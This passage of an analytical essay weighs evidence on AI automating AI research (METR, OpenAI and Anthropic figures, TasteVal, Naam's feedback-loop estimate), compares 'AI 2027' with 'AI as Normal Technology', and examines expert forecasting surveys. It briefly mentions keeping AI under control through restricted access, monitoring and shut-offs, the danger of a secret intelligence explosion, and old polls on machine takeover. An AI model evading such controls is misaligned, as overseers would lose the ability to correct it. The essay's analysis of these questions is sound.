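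Perplexity covers only the first stage of training, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. By this measure, OpenAI's models barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though they became far more capable. Ord worries that the shape of the recent curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured perplexity.

A different output measure also suggests less acceleration at OpenAI than METR found at Anthropic. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports OpenAI's internal estimate that leading models have gained 16.4 index points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI estimates a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024. Naam uses a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon. By that rule, the horizon would double every 3.7 months instead of every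 4.3, which is only 17% faster. The periods overlap, which probably hides some of the change, but a 17% increase is hard to reconcile with a doubling of speed across the industry.

### Twelve times as productive?

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had estimated about half that gain from Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees gave them with little thought, and because one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

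There are reasons to be wary of staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. In METR's survey (2026) of AI use, respondents typically said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of the gain in value of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate such gains.

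OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as a full team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The choice was hypothetical, but this is a better question than asking people to estimate their own productivity, because they have to think harder about losing colleagues and can't simply pick a flattering number.

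Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR put this figure into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's effective output. His calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful as it used to be, so the true gain is smaller if AI writes longer programs to do the same job. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

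### How much research AI can do alone

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, so Claude was in effect rating its own contribution. According to Naam, Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work but completed none of it fully autonomously.

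Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from these figures that Claude might lead most internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Such forecasts depend on the shape of the growth curve. The share grew more than 26-fold in six months, but it cannot do so again because it cannot exceed 100%. The last tasks may also be much harder to hand over than the first.

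OpenAI measured success on individual tasks. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, gives these estimates of how often agents finished a research task on their own:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of tasks they could complete at the same success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months.

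Part of the improvement in agents' success rates may come from changes in which tasks people give them. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers choose which tasks to delegate. If researchers learn to delegate the tasks agents are good at, success rates rise even when the model stays the same. Rates could also fall if researchers start delegating harder tasks.

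The averages cover tasks with very different success rates. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. An agent that monitors a training run overnight spares someone from staying up to do it, but it does little to replace the person who decided what to train.

People also still supplied most of the important ideas. OpenAI's researchers on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. Two months later, for GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited only people. One researcher had no confidence that the human advantage would last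 long.

In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices and ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays daily. These figures measure effort, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that more research activity does not establish faster scientific progress. The number of experiments per researcher has also risen, but so has the supply of chips to run them on.

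PostTrainBench directly tests whether AI can improve AI by giving an agent an openly available model and asking it to raise the model's performance through further training. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, reports that the best score rose from 9.9% in September 2025 to 23.2% in March 2026 and 44.7% by August. With extra computing power, the August system also trained models that together did better than the official, human-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B, a Chinese model. But Qwen3-1.7B is tiny by current standards and much easier to improve than the leading systems.

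### Choosing the right experiment

Because chips for experiments are scarce, the value of automated research also depends on how well AI chooses its experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill on eight open-ended problems typical of AI research. The model being tested designs an experiment, a coding agent carries it out and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next, until it has used up its computing time. The coding agent is the same for every model, so a model gets no credit for being a better programmer.

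A model that reaches an expert's result with half as much computing power for experiments is scored as having twice the expert's taste. The test compared 20 models with 24 human experts, using the best human attempt on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the cost of an average human attempt. The confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's lead over the experts could be slight or very large.

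By this measure, the best models' taste has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores on the problems have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. These results can both be true because when scores are levelling off, small gains in score look like large gains in efficiency. For example, if doubling the computing power raises a score from 80 to 81, a model that gets 81 with the original amount has gained only one point, but it needs half the computing power to reach that score.

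Which measure matters more depends on what limits research. Saving computing is extremely useful to a laboratory that is short of chips and already knows what it wants to find out, but the slower trend is the better guide if the hard part is reaching a new result. TasteVal also gives every model a fixed problem, so it doesn't test whether AI can pick a problem worth solving, which OpenAI's staff think they still do better than AI.

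### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

In September 2026, Naam argued in a guest post on the blog Noahpinion that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He accepted that AI was already helping to improve AI and expected it to improve itself autonomously at some point. But he thought that going from autonomous improvement to runaway superintelligence would need a major conceptual breakthrough.

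A self-sustaining loop can be compared to an epidemic's reproduction number. If each infected person infects at least one other, the disease keeps spreading, and otherwise it dies out. Suppose people improve an AI by 10%, and the better AI then helps to find a further improvement. If that improvement is also 10%, the process can continue without people improving the AI again. If each improvement leads to one only 15% as large, the first 10% brings another 1.5%, then about 0.2%, and the total never reaches 12%.

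In these terms, a loop that is 5 to 10 times too weak returns between 10% and 20% of what goes into it. Progress with AI would still be faster than people could make alone, but it would depend on a continuing supply of human ideas, money and chips, and would slow if that supply slowed.

The return depends on how much a better AI speeds up real research and how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Naam thought benchmarks greatly exaggerated the speedup. In OpenAI's September data, which covered tasks set by its own researchers, agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They reached 80% success on tasks of about 15 minutes, whereas benchmark scores implied about 11 hours for the best OpenAI model.

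In November he repeated the comparison with newer data. The task length at 80% success was about nine minutes at Google and, after he allowed for vague requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmarks still implied lengths at least 33 times longer. This is a concern for anyone who wants to leave AI alone with a month of research, because a long project has many short steps and a single bad one can ruin it.

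However, the comparison looks so bad partly because of the 80% standard. OpenAI's agents succeed on 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, so they probably reach 50% at around two hours. That is about eight times the task length they manage at 80%, whereas in METR's tests it is about five times, so failures on real work seem to depend less on length and more on other things, such as the kind of task. A researcher who can check the result and try again may get a lot of use from an agent that fails half the time.

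Later measurements give mixed support to Naam's calculation. METR's assessment covers how much AI speeds up research as a whole, including failures and the time people spend fixing them. If that effect is three times as large as Naam assumed, the loop is too weak by a factor of only about 1.7 to 3.3. TasteVal suggests that AI can also get more out of the available computing power, which would strengthen the loop. OpenAI's small gain in index points, however, supports the calculation.

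But even a doubling in speed doesn't show that a loop sustains itself. Suppose one model makes research twice as fast as people alone, and its successor does the same. Research then stays at double its old pace and doesn't accelerate further. For progress to keep accelerating, each model has to speed up research more than the one before did, and by enough to make up for the harder problems that remain.

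There are some signs that AI's help is growing in this way. METR thought AI's share of the acceleration at Anthropic had increased over time, and the work Claude leads has expanded quickly. It is much less clear how fast the problems are getting harder. METR saw no strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic. This would seriously weaken Naam's argument if outsiders could confirm it, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

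## "AI as Normal Technology": the case against a break

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, think that even a self-sustaining loop inside an AI company would not transform the world quickly. *AI as Normal Technology*, which they published in April 2025, two weeks after "AI 2027" came out, forecast that AI's economic and social effects would take decades to unfold. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still have large effects. An interviewer for Persuasion (2026) objected that anything on the scale of electricity still feels pretty abnormal. By "normal", Kapoor and Narayanan mainly mean that change comes gradually and that people and institutions shape it along the way.

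Good, Aschenbrenner and "AI 2027" all describe a threshold after which AI drives its own progress. Kapoor and Narayanan also describe a feedback loop, but one with no threshold, in which people try out products in hospitals, offices and factories and developers learn from the failures.

### Methods, products and adoption

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish between better AI methods, the products that use them, and adoption, when people change how they work. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan splits adoption into two stages and illustrates each of the resulting four stages with software. The last column summarises the limits the essay describes.

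| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Computing power, and researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Making an unreliable model dependable |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Learning new habits, and which mistakes to expect |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Reorganising firms and changing rules |

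The argument depends least on how fast AI methods improve, because Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI's effects to be slow even if methods improve arbitrarily fast. They also suspect that AI research is prone to herding, since the field neglected neural networks for decades. They cite a study of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers.

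Self-driving cars are the best example in "AI as Normal Technology" of a limit on how fast products can improve. The game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more places and collect more data, but this took more than two decades because each round could be only a little more ambitious than the last without endangering people.

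Failures also make cautious users slower to adopt AI. Epic, a hospital software company, developed a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The developers had trained it partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it relied partly on doctors having already spotted the sepsis. Kapoor and Narayanan also examined about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or setting insurance rates, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical methods.

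Outside such areas, headline figures can exaggerate adoption. One survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The researchers estimated that it raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that AI made each hour of use about 25% more productive.

### Forty years of electric factories

The historical precedent for this delay is electrification. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners at first gained little by switching from steam. Narayanan explained to O'Reilly in *Is AI a "Normal Technology"?* that steam factories had big, centralised power plants, and that the large gains came once owners used electricity to power small machines where they were needed. Owners had to redesign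 their buildings around production lines, give workers more autonomy and change how they hired and trained.

Steam had also been slow. The IMF (2025) recounts the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that its gains in Britain came only after 1830, partly because the sectors that used steam were at first too small for even a revolutionary improvement in them to have much effect on the whole economy.

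These cases make a long delay plausible, but they don't show how long AI's delay would be. The economist Paul Krugman accepts electrification as a good comparison, but gives equal weight to two other episodes. Productivity boomed after the Second World War without any radical new technology, and the boom that computers brought in the 1990s and 2000s faded early. Someone choosing among these precedents could forecast a long wait followed by a boom, or a modest boom that soon ends.

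Electricity also differs from AI in that it could power a laboratory but could not design a better generator or work out a new factory layout. AI can do some of the research and planning that adoption requires, so part of the delay might shrink as AI improves. Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that planning is only part of the problem. American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century, although its drawbacks are well known.

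### Power instead of intelligence

Chalmers defined his most advanced AI by analogy with the gap between a mouse and a person. Kapoor and Narayanan reject this kind of comparison, because nobody can measure the intelligence of different species on a single scale. They prefer to consider power, the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have almost the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, and Kapoor and Narayanan see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who use it.

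Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor concede that in chess, a person working with a program can hardly do better than accept its moves, but they expect few important tasks to be like this. They think that in many fields chance limits performance, and that trained people have nearly reached the limit. They make two testable predictions: AI will not do much better than trained teams at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

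In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander argued for the "AI 2027" team that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are close to the limit of how well it can be done. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that they had meant people with modern training, data and simple software, whose abilities do not come from biology alone. This removes the objection from evolution, but only a contest with AI could show that such people have nearly reached the limit.

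The emphasis on power also leads to a different view of safety. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can still prevent AI from gaining dangerous power by restricting its access, monitoring it and building in automatic shut-offs. Their forecast therefore depends partly on people following this advice. Companies such as Google DeepMind, which already lets agents control some of its computing resources, have reasons not to follow it.

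### A timeline without a date

Kapoor and Narayanan describe their forecast as the median outcome and give no probabilities. When members of the "AI 2027" team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said much like 2025. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045. They write that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, people could usefully have prepared for factories, but trying to predict computers would have been futile.

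Kapoor and Narayanan became more specific in November 2025, in a joint statement with three "AI 2027" authors, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk. In it, they say they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful.

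Clear wins for AI in forecasting or persuasion would also count against their view, as would a sudden spread of automation across the economy. They admit that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong. However, in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that a technical breakthrough should not make readers more sceptical of their view, just as the disappointing release of GPT-5 should not have won readers over. This is consistent, because their argument is about what happens after a capability exists, but it means that most of the evidence that could refute them would arrive late.

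### Would self-improving AI escape the limits?

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote little about recursive self-improvement in the original essay. They noted that AI development already relies heavily on AI, so they expected automation to increase gradually, with no single turning point. In the guide, they added that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because some obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the AI. For example, redesigning a model does not remove the need to run drug trials or change laws.

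A method might take two years to invent, two more to turn into a reliable product, and 15 to spread. If AI could do the inventing in a day, the full effects would arrive after 17 years instead of 19.

This argument is persuasive about hospitals, but much less so about AI companies. A company that automates its own research invents, develops and uses the technology itself, so it needs no one else to adopt it. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out that researchers in "AI 2027" develop superintelligence in relative isolation. In that situation, the fifteen years in the example might shrink to a few months. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, adds that automated research could greatly speed up AI progress while most of the public barely notices, at least at first.

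Kapoor and Narayanan therefore need a second claim, that a laboratory cannot produce strong AGI by itself. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argued that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside organisations, and that this limits the pace. Much knowledge about how an organisation works exists only in the heads of its staff. Ajeya Cotra, who debated him, asked what would happen if AI became better at applying what it learned in data-rich areas to areas with less data. A model that could learn a new job from a few examples would need far less practice in each workplace. Nobody has shown that such a model is impossible, and this may be the weakest point in Kapoor and Narayanan's case.

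The other common reply is that digital work can spread faster than electric motors did, because an AI company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day without anyone rebuilding a factory. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that making a model available (deployment) does not mean that people adopt it (diffusion). Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day.

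That example also suggests that adoption can speed up quickly. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so a better product quickly removed an obstacle that had looked like human habit. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that instant deployment has probably made adoption slightly faster. The effect could be much larger with strong AGI, because it could take on an existing job as a new employee does, without waiting for the firm to reorganise around a tool.

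The limits don't apply to some harms, even with today's AI. In a May 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on whether defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do. Someone can accept their forecast for jobs and still worry about cyberattacks next year, as Thompson does.

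### Where the two sides really disagree

In July 2025, authors from both sides attended a workshop that looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. This surprise led to the joint statement. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it came close to strong AGI, with industries gradually handing tasks over to it. Both thought AI might soon beat experts on most existing benchmarks, but that at the end of 2029 it might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

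Some of their remaining differences are matters of degree. Everyone who signed agreed that benchmark scores exaggerate how useful AI is at work, but the "AI 2027" authors thought that some benchmarks still gave important evidence about the automation of AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan thought that even superhuman scores on coding benchmarks would not mean AI could replace software engineers.

The fundamental disagreement is whether automated research can produce strong AGI. "AI 2027" expected progress to accelerate dramatically once AI took over AI research, and considered strong AGI more likely than not within a decade. Kapoor and Narayanan expected a shortage of real-world data and experience to hold progress back. Neither side would expect a normal world if strong AGI did arrive within that decade.

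The agreement about the near future did not last. In November 2025, everyone who signed thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the "AI 2027" signatories only barely agreed. A year later, the AI Futures Project's forecasters saw a serious chance of AGI before 2028.

### What happened in 2026

Technical progress in 2026 was faster than Kapoor and Narayanan's tone suggested, though not always faster than their predictions. The joint statement listed ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, among the benchmarks AI might master by 2027 or 2028. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and ARC Prize verified the result. The model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

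Progress in mathematics is harder to reconcile with "AI as Normal Technology". The joint statement predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, yet in November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved since 1859. The prediction may still hold because of the word "independently", since people often still choose the problems and guide the work. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof without real-world tests such as clinical trials. That fits the contrast between AlphaZero and self-driving cars. But it is hard to argue that AI rarely surpasses people at important intellectual work, unless people get credit for whatever their AI finds.

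In May 2026, Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues objected that the supposedly single prompt ran to many thousands of lines, that students often build toy operating systems, and that Google had not released the code. They still counted it as part of the growing evidence that agents can do some kinds of work for very long periods with little or no help. Six months earlier, the joint statement had predicted that AI would not be able to work alone for long periods before strong AGI. Either that prediction was wrong or it holds only for a wider range of tasks.

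Evidence from AI research is mixed. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in September 2025 that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, by which they evidently meant more than AI assistance. That looks too confident given METR's finding that AI has substantially sped up progress at Anthropic. But Naam's calculation supports them, since it finds that the self-improvement loop is still several times too weak to sustain itself.

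The economic evidence favours them much more clearly. In May 2026 Thompson agreed that the economy looked as it should if AI were a normal technology. Growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. Growth has since picked up, but partly because companies are spending so much to build data centres. Output per hour is a better measure of the benefits of using AI. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that it grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of the range of annual growth over the past two years.

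If AI eventually doubled what people produce in 30% of their working hours, output per hour would rise by 30%. If this took ten years, it would add about 2.7% a year to productivity, more than doubling the current rate of growth. Over thirty years it would add about 0.9% a year, which would be hard to distinguish at first from ordinary fluctuations. Productivity figures so far show no sign of the ten-year pace.

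Unremarkable productivity statistics for 2026 cannot decide between the two narratives, because both predicted them. "AI 2027" also expected AI to spread gradually until strong AGI was close. Cotra's question suggests a more useful test, which is whether new models can take over unfamiliar jobs without months of practice in each workplace. If they can, Kapoor and Narayanan's main speed limit is weakening, even if the productivity statistics have not yet changed. If every new job still needs its own long period of trial and error, superhuman scores in mathematics and coding will be a poor guide to when the rest of the economy changes.

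## How the narratives affect what researchers, forecasters and the public expect

"AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" both aim to change what readers expect of the next few decades, but it is hard to tell how well they succeed. Surveys show that many AI researchers take an intelligence explosion seriously, but they could have reached that view through their own work. Surveys also show that changing the wording of a question can shift forecasts by decades. Testing whether a narrative changes people's minds requires giving it to some people and not to others, then comparing their answers.

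### What AI researchers expect

In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists on how long it would take computers to reach adult human intelligence. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports that most of them expected it to take at least 50 years. Michie also asked about the risk that machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered thought the risk was negligible, and most of the others thought it was substantial.

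AI Impacts ran a much larger series of surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, of researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which 2,778 people answered. In each round, a few hundred respondents read a short version of the explosion argument and judged how likely it was to be broadly correct. It said that once AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years.

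| Typical answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Explosive technological progress 2 years after human-level AI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same after 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than people 2 years after human-level AI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same after 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Even odds that machines can do every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
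| Even odds that machines can do every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

Between the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and prominent scientists signed public letters about the dangers of AI. Researchers' forecast date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier, but the survey showed no change in their opinion of the explosion argument. These events seem to have changed researchers' views on when human-level AI would arrive much more than their views on what would happen next. However, the middle answer option covers 20 percentage points, so the typical view of the argument could have risen from 42% to 59% without showing up in the results.

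The typical respondent gave the argument for an intelligence explosion even odds, but in the same surveys gave only a 10% chance that AI would become vastly better than people within two years of reaching human level. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median researcher did not expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously.

These answers are now three years old. In July 2025 Katja Grace wrote that results from a 2024 round "should be out soon", in reply to a forum question by AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024*. The peer-reviewed version of the paper, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published that October, still includes no survey data from after 2023, so it cannot reflect any effect of "Situational Awareness", "AI 2027" or METR's findings at Anthropic.

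The Forecasting Research Institute began to fill this gap in June 2025, when it started the panel described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel, which includes superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments), had completed three rounds of questions by that autumn. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that the median expert on the panel expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. Kapoor and Narayanan could accept an effect that large, since they compare AI with electricity.

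### How wording moves the date

The dates in the last two rows of the table seem inconsistent. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. Yet the respondents' dates for the two milestones were 75 years apart in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

Grace and colleagues don't know the reason but suggest several possible ones. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people who answered about occupations had first thought about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, a field close to their own work and the one where AI has since advanced fastest.

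Respondents may also have pictured hospitals and shops adopting the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility. If so, they thought about what a machine can do when considering tasks, but about how the economy would have to change when considering occupations. The gap would then resemble the disagreement between "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology".

The format of the question also affects the forecasts. Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents a probability, such as 50%, and asked for the year. They gave the other half a year, such as 20 years from now, and asked for the probability. The first group put even odds on machines doing every task within 17 years, and the second group put even odds on it within 34 years. The published estimate of 2047 combines the two groups' answers. It also depends on how the analysts fit a curve to each person's answers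 and average the curves. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that these steps require a number of judgements.

The year 2047, which many people quote as the date AI experts expect, is one of several dates that the same survey supports. Changing the question's format moved the date by 17 years, and asking about occupations instead of tasks moved it by 69, whereas the arrival of ChatGPT and other events in the 14 months between rounds moved it by 13. The 13-year shift is still informative because the wording stayed the same in both rounds, so trends in these surveys deserve more trust than any of the dates.

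Probability estimates can be even more sensitive to how a question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million between versions of the question. The estimates were much lower when the question gave the odds of other unlikely events as examples.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the institute asked its expert panel what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, nevertheless said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI that outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. An expert who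 is certain that progress will fall just short of rapid, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid anyway, should answer 25% while believing that the rapid scenario has no chance.

### Who answers

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and how soon after that machines would greatly surpass everyone in most professions.

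| Group | Replies | Even odds of human-level AI | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
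| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

Bostrom used this survey and others like it in *Superintelligence* to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Fisher and Severini object that the polls hide the assumptions behind the date. They write that Bostrom rejects Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments but relies on the opinions of a community that those arguments had strongly influenced. In their view, this presents the old claims as survey results, which look like neutral science. They add that people who think AGI is a meaningless topic are unlikely to fill in a questionnaire about it.

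The table supports part of this charge. About two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. The invitation also mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, although the questions left out words like "singularity" to avoid associating the survey with any camp. The AGI researchers replied at the highest rate and gave the earliest date. If each group's median counted equally, the estimated chance of superintelligence within 30 years would fall from 75% to about 64%.

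But the choice of group changes the date by only about ten years. It matters far more for the step to superintelligence, which the AGI researchers gave a 90% probability and the most-cited authors 50%. Even 50% is high for senior researchers who mostly had no connection with the organisers, though only 29 of them replied.

Other surveys show the same pattern. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 81% of respondents thought machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. Three years later, 21 people at an AGI conference expected a machine to pass the Turing test by about 2040. Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed randomly chosen attendees of three AI conferences in 2018, and attendees of the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than the others.

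The AI Impacts surveys reach far beyond AGI enthusiasts, but only 15% of the people contacted in 2023 took part. Grace and colleagues found that most of the groups they could identify responded at similar rates, which is reassuring. However, they could not check whether people who find the subject silly were less likely to respond.

Fisher and Severini's deeper complaint is about where the opinions come from, which no questionnaire can settle. One researcher may expect human-level AI by 2047 after years of watching models improve, and another after reading Kurzweil as a teenager, but both would give the same answer. So a survey provides little independent support for a narrative that its respondents have read. Someone persuaded by "Situational Awareness", and then further by a poll of people it also persuaded, has counted the same argument twice. Fisher and Severini therefore want a broader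 idea of expertise. In their view, forecasts of what AI will do to society depend heavily on beliefs about technological change, and knowing how to train a neural network gives nobody special authority on how technology changes.

### Inside and outside the companies

Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

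This result is less surprising given how Field and colleagues recruited the participants. Seven of the 25 had written papers found by searching for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion". Eight came from conference workshops, including one on models that improve themselves without human supervision. The other ten came through recommendations and contacts at a training programme for AI safety researchers. Field and colleagues contacted critics of the explosion idea and asked participants to suggest people who disagreed with them. But nearly everyone they spoke to had a connection to the subject, so "20 of 25" should not be read as "80% of AI researchers". Claude also classified the participants' views on risk from the transcripts, which adds some uncertainty to the count.

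The interviews are more useful for explaining why company researchers and academics disagree. Researchers at the leading companies said that their colleagues regularly discussed recursive improvement and that their bosses encouraged it. One former company researcher recalled many arguments that progress would stop, all of which had turned out to be wrong. A participant said that raising the subject in universities could get someone "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor explained that academics treat scepticism as a sign of knowledge. They also have reason to be sceptical, because the field has a decades-long record of broken promises.

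Participants also suggested less flattering explanations: people who already believe in rapid progress leave universities to join the companies, and the companies have an incentive to exaggerate to impress investors. If the company researchers have seen more, outsiders should move towards their view, but if believers are more likely to take those jobs, their agreement is weak evidence. Interviewing the same people before and after they changed jobs would help to separate these possibilities.

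Some of the vocabulary clearly comes from the older writings. One company researcher defended the word "singularity" and compared it to an event horizon, because it was impossible to picture the world after someone had built a machine that rapidly improved itself. Vinge made almost exactly the same claim in 1983. The same researcher said that if METR's time-horizon trend held, "you can put it on a calendar". However, a professor from China told Field and colleagues that people on the social network Weibo don't believe in an intelligence explosion, and that Chinese companies mostly want to make money from applications.

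### Whether reading changes minds

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the common complaint that doomsday narratives distract from harms AI already causes. In three online experiments in the United States and Britain, people read different portrayals of AI's risks. The experiments had 10,800 participants, according to a post by Hoes quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. People who had read dramatic warnings were still very concerned about present problems. Hoes concluded, in a statement from the University of Zurich, that discussing long-term risks does not automatically draw attention away from present ones.

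This is good evidence against the complaint, but weak evidence about the timelines readers expect. A reader could finish a doomsday story expecting superintelligence ten years sooner and still worry as much as before about biased hiring software, or could become more frightened of AI without changing when they expect superintelligence to arrive.

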